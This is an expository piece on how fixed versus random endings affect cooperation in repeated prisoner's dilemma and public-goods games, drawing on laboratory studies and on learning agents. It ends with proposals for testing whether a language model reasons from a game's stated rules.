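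Cooperation unravelled so little because players reacted quickly. A player who defects gains 1 point per second until the partner responds, then loses 1 point per second until the end. In the short fixed games, cooperators who started against a defector took about 1.4 seconds to stop cooperating. If partners react as quickly later in the game, defecting brings a net gain only in the last 2.8 seconds, which is close to when experienced pairs stopped cooperating.

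A random end reduced cooperation in short games, which Bigoni and colleagues attribute to learning. They calculate that someone who always defects against a conditional cooperator earns an average of 0.14 points per second in short games with a fixed end, but 0.48 in those with a random end. Two cooperators earn 1 point per second under either rule, so defecting looks like a smaller mistake under a random end.

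These averages weight every game equally, whatever its length. In a random game that stops after one second, the defector earns 2 points per second throughout, because the partner never has time to respond. But such short games add few points to anyone's total. With the reaction times that Bigoni and colleagues measured, a defector earns about 2.8 points per game under the fixed end and 3.1 under the random one, compared with an average of 20 for a cooperator with a cooperative partner. The true incentives are therefore almost the same under both ends. If the learning explanation is right, players cooperated less under the random end because very short games misled them about how much defection earns.

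Bigoni and colleagues also ran games with the same durations as the short random ones, but told players the duration before each game. Comparing this group with the others, they conclude that variation in length and its unpredictability both slowed the move towards cooperation, and that unpredictability had the larger effect.

### Why averages and end effects can come apart

A sharp drop in cooperation in the last rounds may barely change the average. Normann and Wallace found significantly less cooperation in rounds 20, 21 and 22 when players knew when the game would end, and no comparable drop under the other termination rules. With a known end, cooperation averaged 44.2% over the first 19 rounds and 41.8% over all 22, which implies about 27% in the last three. The drop lowered the overall average by only 2.4 points because it covered only three rounds. In a four-round game, a three-round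 drop would affect most of the data.

Experiments with public goods show this for larger groups. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2025) divided 180 students into groups of four and gave each student five tokens per round. Students earned $1 for each token they kept, while each token they invested paid 50 cents to every member of the group, including themselves. A student who keeps a token gains 50 cents in that round but loses $1 per token in each later round if the others respond by investing nothing. An average of half a further round is therefore enough to sustain full investment. Some groups had a 5/6 chance of continuing after each round, which gives an average of five further rounds, while others played exactly 6 or 11 rounds.

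| Average tokens invested, out of 5 | First three rounds | Last three rounds | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random end, six rounds on average | 2.78 | 2.75 | 2.72 |
| Fixed at 6 rounds | 2.64 | 1.89 | 2.26 |
| Fixed at 11 rounds | 2.49 | 0.98 | 1.88 |

Investment was similar at the start, and most of the gap opened up later. The students played only one game, so the effect did not depend on experience with earlier games. Part of the difference in whole-game averages could arise without any difference in behaviour, because five of the 15 groups with a random end had stopped before round 4. Their averages include only early rounds, when investment was high under every rule. Comparing groups within the same round avoids this problem. In round 6, groups that knew it was the last invested 1.08 tokens and groups with a random end invested 2.20, although only five of the random groups had lasted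 that long.

Anderson and colleagues summarise two earlier public-goods studies, neither of which found significantly higher contributions overall under a random end. Tan and Wei (2014) compared games of ten fixed rounds with games that had a 90% chance of continuing after each round, and saw contributions fall steeply in late rounds only under the fixed end. Lugovskyy and colleagues (2017) compared five fixed rounds with an 80% chance of continuing, but did find higher average contributions under the random end in groups of four.

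Cooperation can fall in the last round, an end effect, for two reasons. Some players cooperate only because they expect to gain from it later, so they stop when there is no later round. Others would return a partner's cooperation even in the last round, but stop because they expect the partner to defect. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, separated these motives in a game with a random end and 180 participants. In every round, each player made one choice in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. The second mover in each pair also made separate choices for a partner who cooperated and one who defected. A second mover who returned cooperation only if the game would continue was therefore acting strategically, whatever they expected of the partner. Most cooperation was strategic, even though the continuation probability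 was too low for the threat of later defection to sustain cooperation between purely selfish players. Such players can still gain from cooperating if they think their partner might return it in the last round.

Uncertainty about the end can also move defection to the middle of the game. Bruttel and colleagues let 384 participants decide whether to learn the length of a game that would last between 7 and 17 rounds. The lengths were equally likely except for 11, 12 and 13, which were rarer. About 22% of participants chose not to know. Between the second-to-last round and the last, cooperation fell from 38% to 14% when both players knew the length, and from 33% to 30% when neither did.

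Uninformed pairs also cooperated more at first, but after round 4 they cooperated less than informed pairs, though not significantly. The researchers suggest that uninformed players defected early because they feared that their partner would do so first. No game could end before round 7, so the players can't have thought that round 5 was the last. Average cooperation over the whole game did not differ significantly between the groups. Players chose whether to learn the game's length, so the high initial cooperation may have arisen because more trusting people chose not to know, rather than because of ignorance itself. There were also few pairs in which neither player knew the length.

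### Unravelling in trained agents

Students can work out in advance that a last round undermines cooperation in the round before it, but agents that learn by trial and error would have to discover this one round at a time. Suppose two agents cooperate throughout a ten-round game and punish any defection. If one learns to defect in round 10, its total rises from 30 to 32 points. Once both do so, each gets 28. Defecting in round 9 as well then raises an agent's total from 28 to 30, until the other agent follows and both fall to 26. Each change helps the agent that makes it first but leaves both worse off once the other follows.

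This process can start only if the agents sometimes reach the last round and can recognise it. An agent that remembers only the previous round can punish defection but can't tell which round it is in. In a game with ten fixed rounds, it would have to choose between cooperating from the start, for 30 points, and defecting from the start, for 5 + 9 = 14. Hiding the round number can therefore protect cooperation much as a random end does. Partial-episode bootstrapping can also protect it, because the learning algorithm estimates the value of round 10 as if the game continued. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threat of punishment then deters defection in every round if the discount factor per round is at least 0.5.

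These calculations assume that the agents have already learned to punish defection, which a random end can't teach them to do. If an agent's partner cooperates or defects regardless of what happened before, defecting is the best response under any ending rule.

Games between trained agents can differ from the laboratory version, as in Melting Pot, the suite of multi-agent games that includes Coins. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes a prisoner's dilemma for eight players, who move around a map and collect items that stand for cooperation or defection. When two players meet, the items they carry determine their rewards. If only the victim of a defection retaliates, and the defector is equally likely to meet any of the seven other players, it will meet its victim an average of once in its next seven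 meetings.

The discount factor adds another constraint. Agents typically discount per step, and a meeting may take many steps to arrange. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 meets the same partner at regular intervals in an episode that never ends. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation only if the meetings are at most 68 steps apart. At 100 steps, all future meetings together have only 0.58 times the weight of the current one, so the agent does better by defecting even though there is no last round.

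Some repeated games, such as Coins, end at random, so an agent that counts steps can't recognise the last one. The adaptation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma also ends at random, but it has a maximum length, so in theory cooperation still unravels backwards from the last possible round. This affects learning agents only if they reach that round often enough to learn from it.

### Testing whether a language model follows the stated rule

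A language model asked to play the prisoner's dilemma may already have read about it. If the model defects in every round of a ten-round game, it may have reasoned backward from the last round, or it may be repeating a familiar conclusion. Likewise, a model that cooperates when the end is random may be relying on a rule of thumb that random endings support cooperation. The model's written explanation can't show which it did, because a remembered argument and a fresh calculation may look the same.

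Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs offer a better test. At a continuation probability of 1/2, the threat supports joint cooperation in only one of the two games, though the prompts would differ in only two numbers. A model that applies the rule of thumb would cooperate equally often in both games, while one that works out the incentives should cooperate more in the game where the threat supports cooperation, provided it predicts that its partner will do the same.

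A second comparison would change only the distribution of lengths. A 50% chance of continuing after each round gives an average of two rounds, as does drawing a length of 1, 2 or 3 rounds with equal probability. With a temptation ratio of 0.83, the first rule can sustain cooperation, but under the second, cooperation unravels backward from round 3, the last possible round. If the model cooperates equally often under both rules, it is probably responding to the word "random" or to the average length.

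The experimenter should repeat both comparisons with the game disguised, for instance as two firms sharing a water supply, and with different numbers in the same ratios. The model should also choose separately for the last round and for earlier rounds, as participants did in Reuben and Suetens's experiment. If it defects only in the last round, it is responding to the lack of a future. If it makes the same choice in both, its behaviour does not depend on whether the game will continue, even if it can explain backward unravelling.
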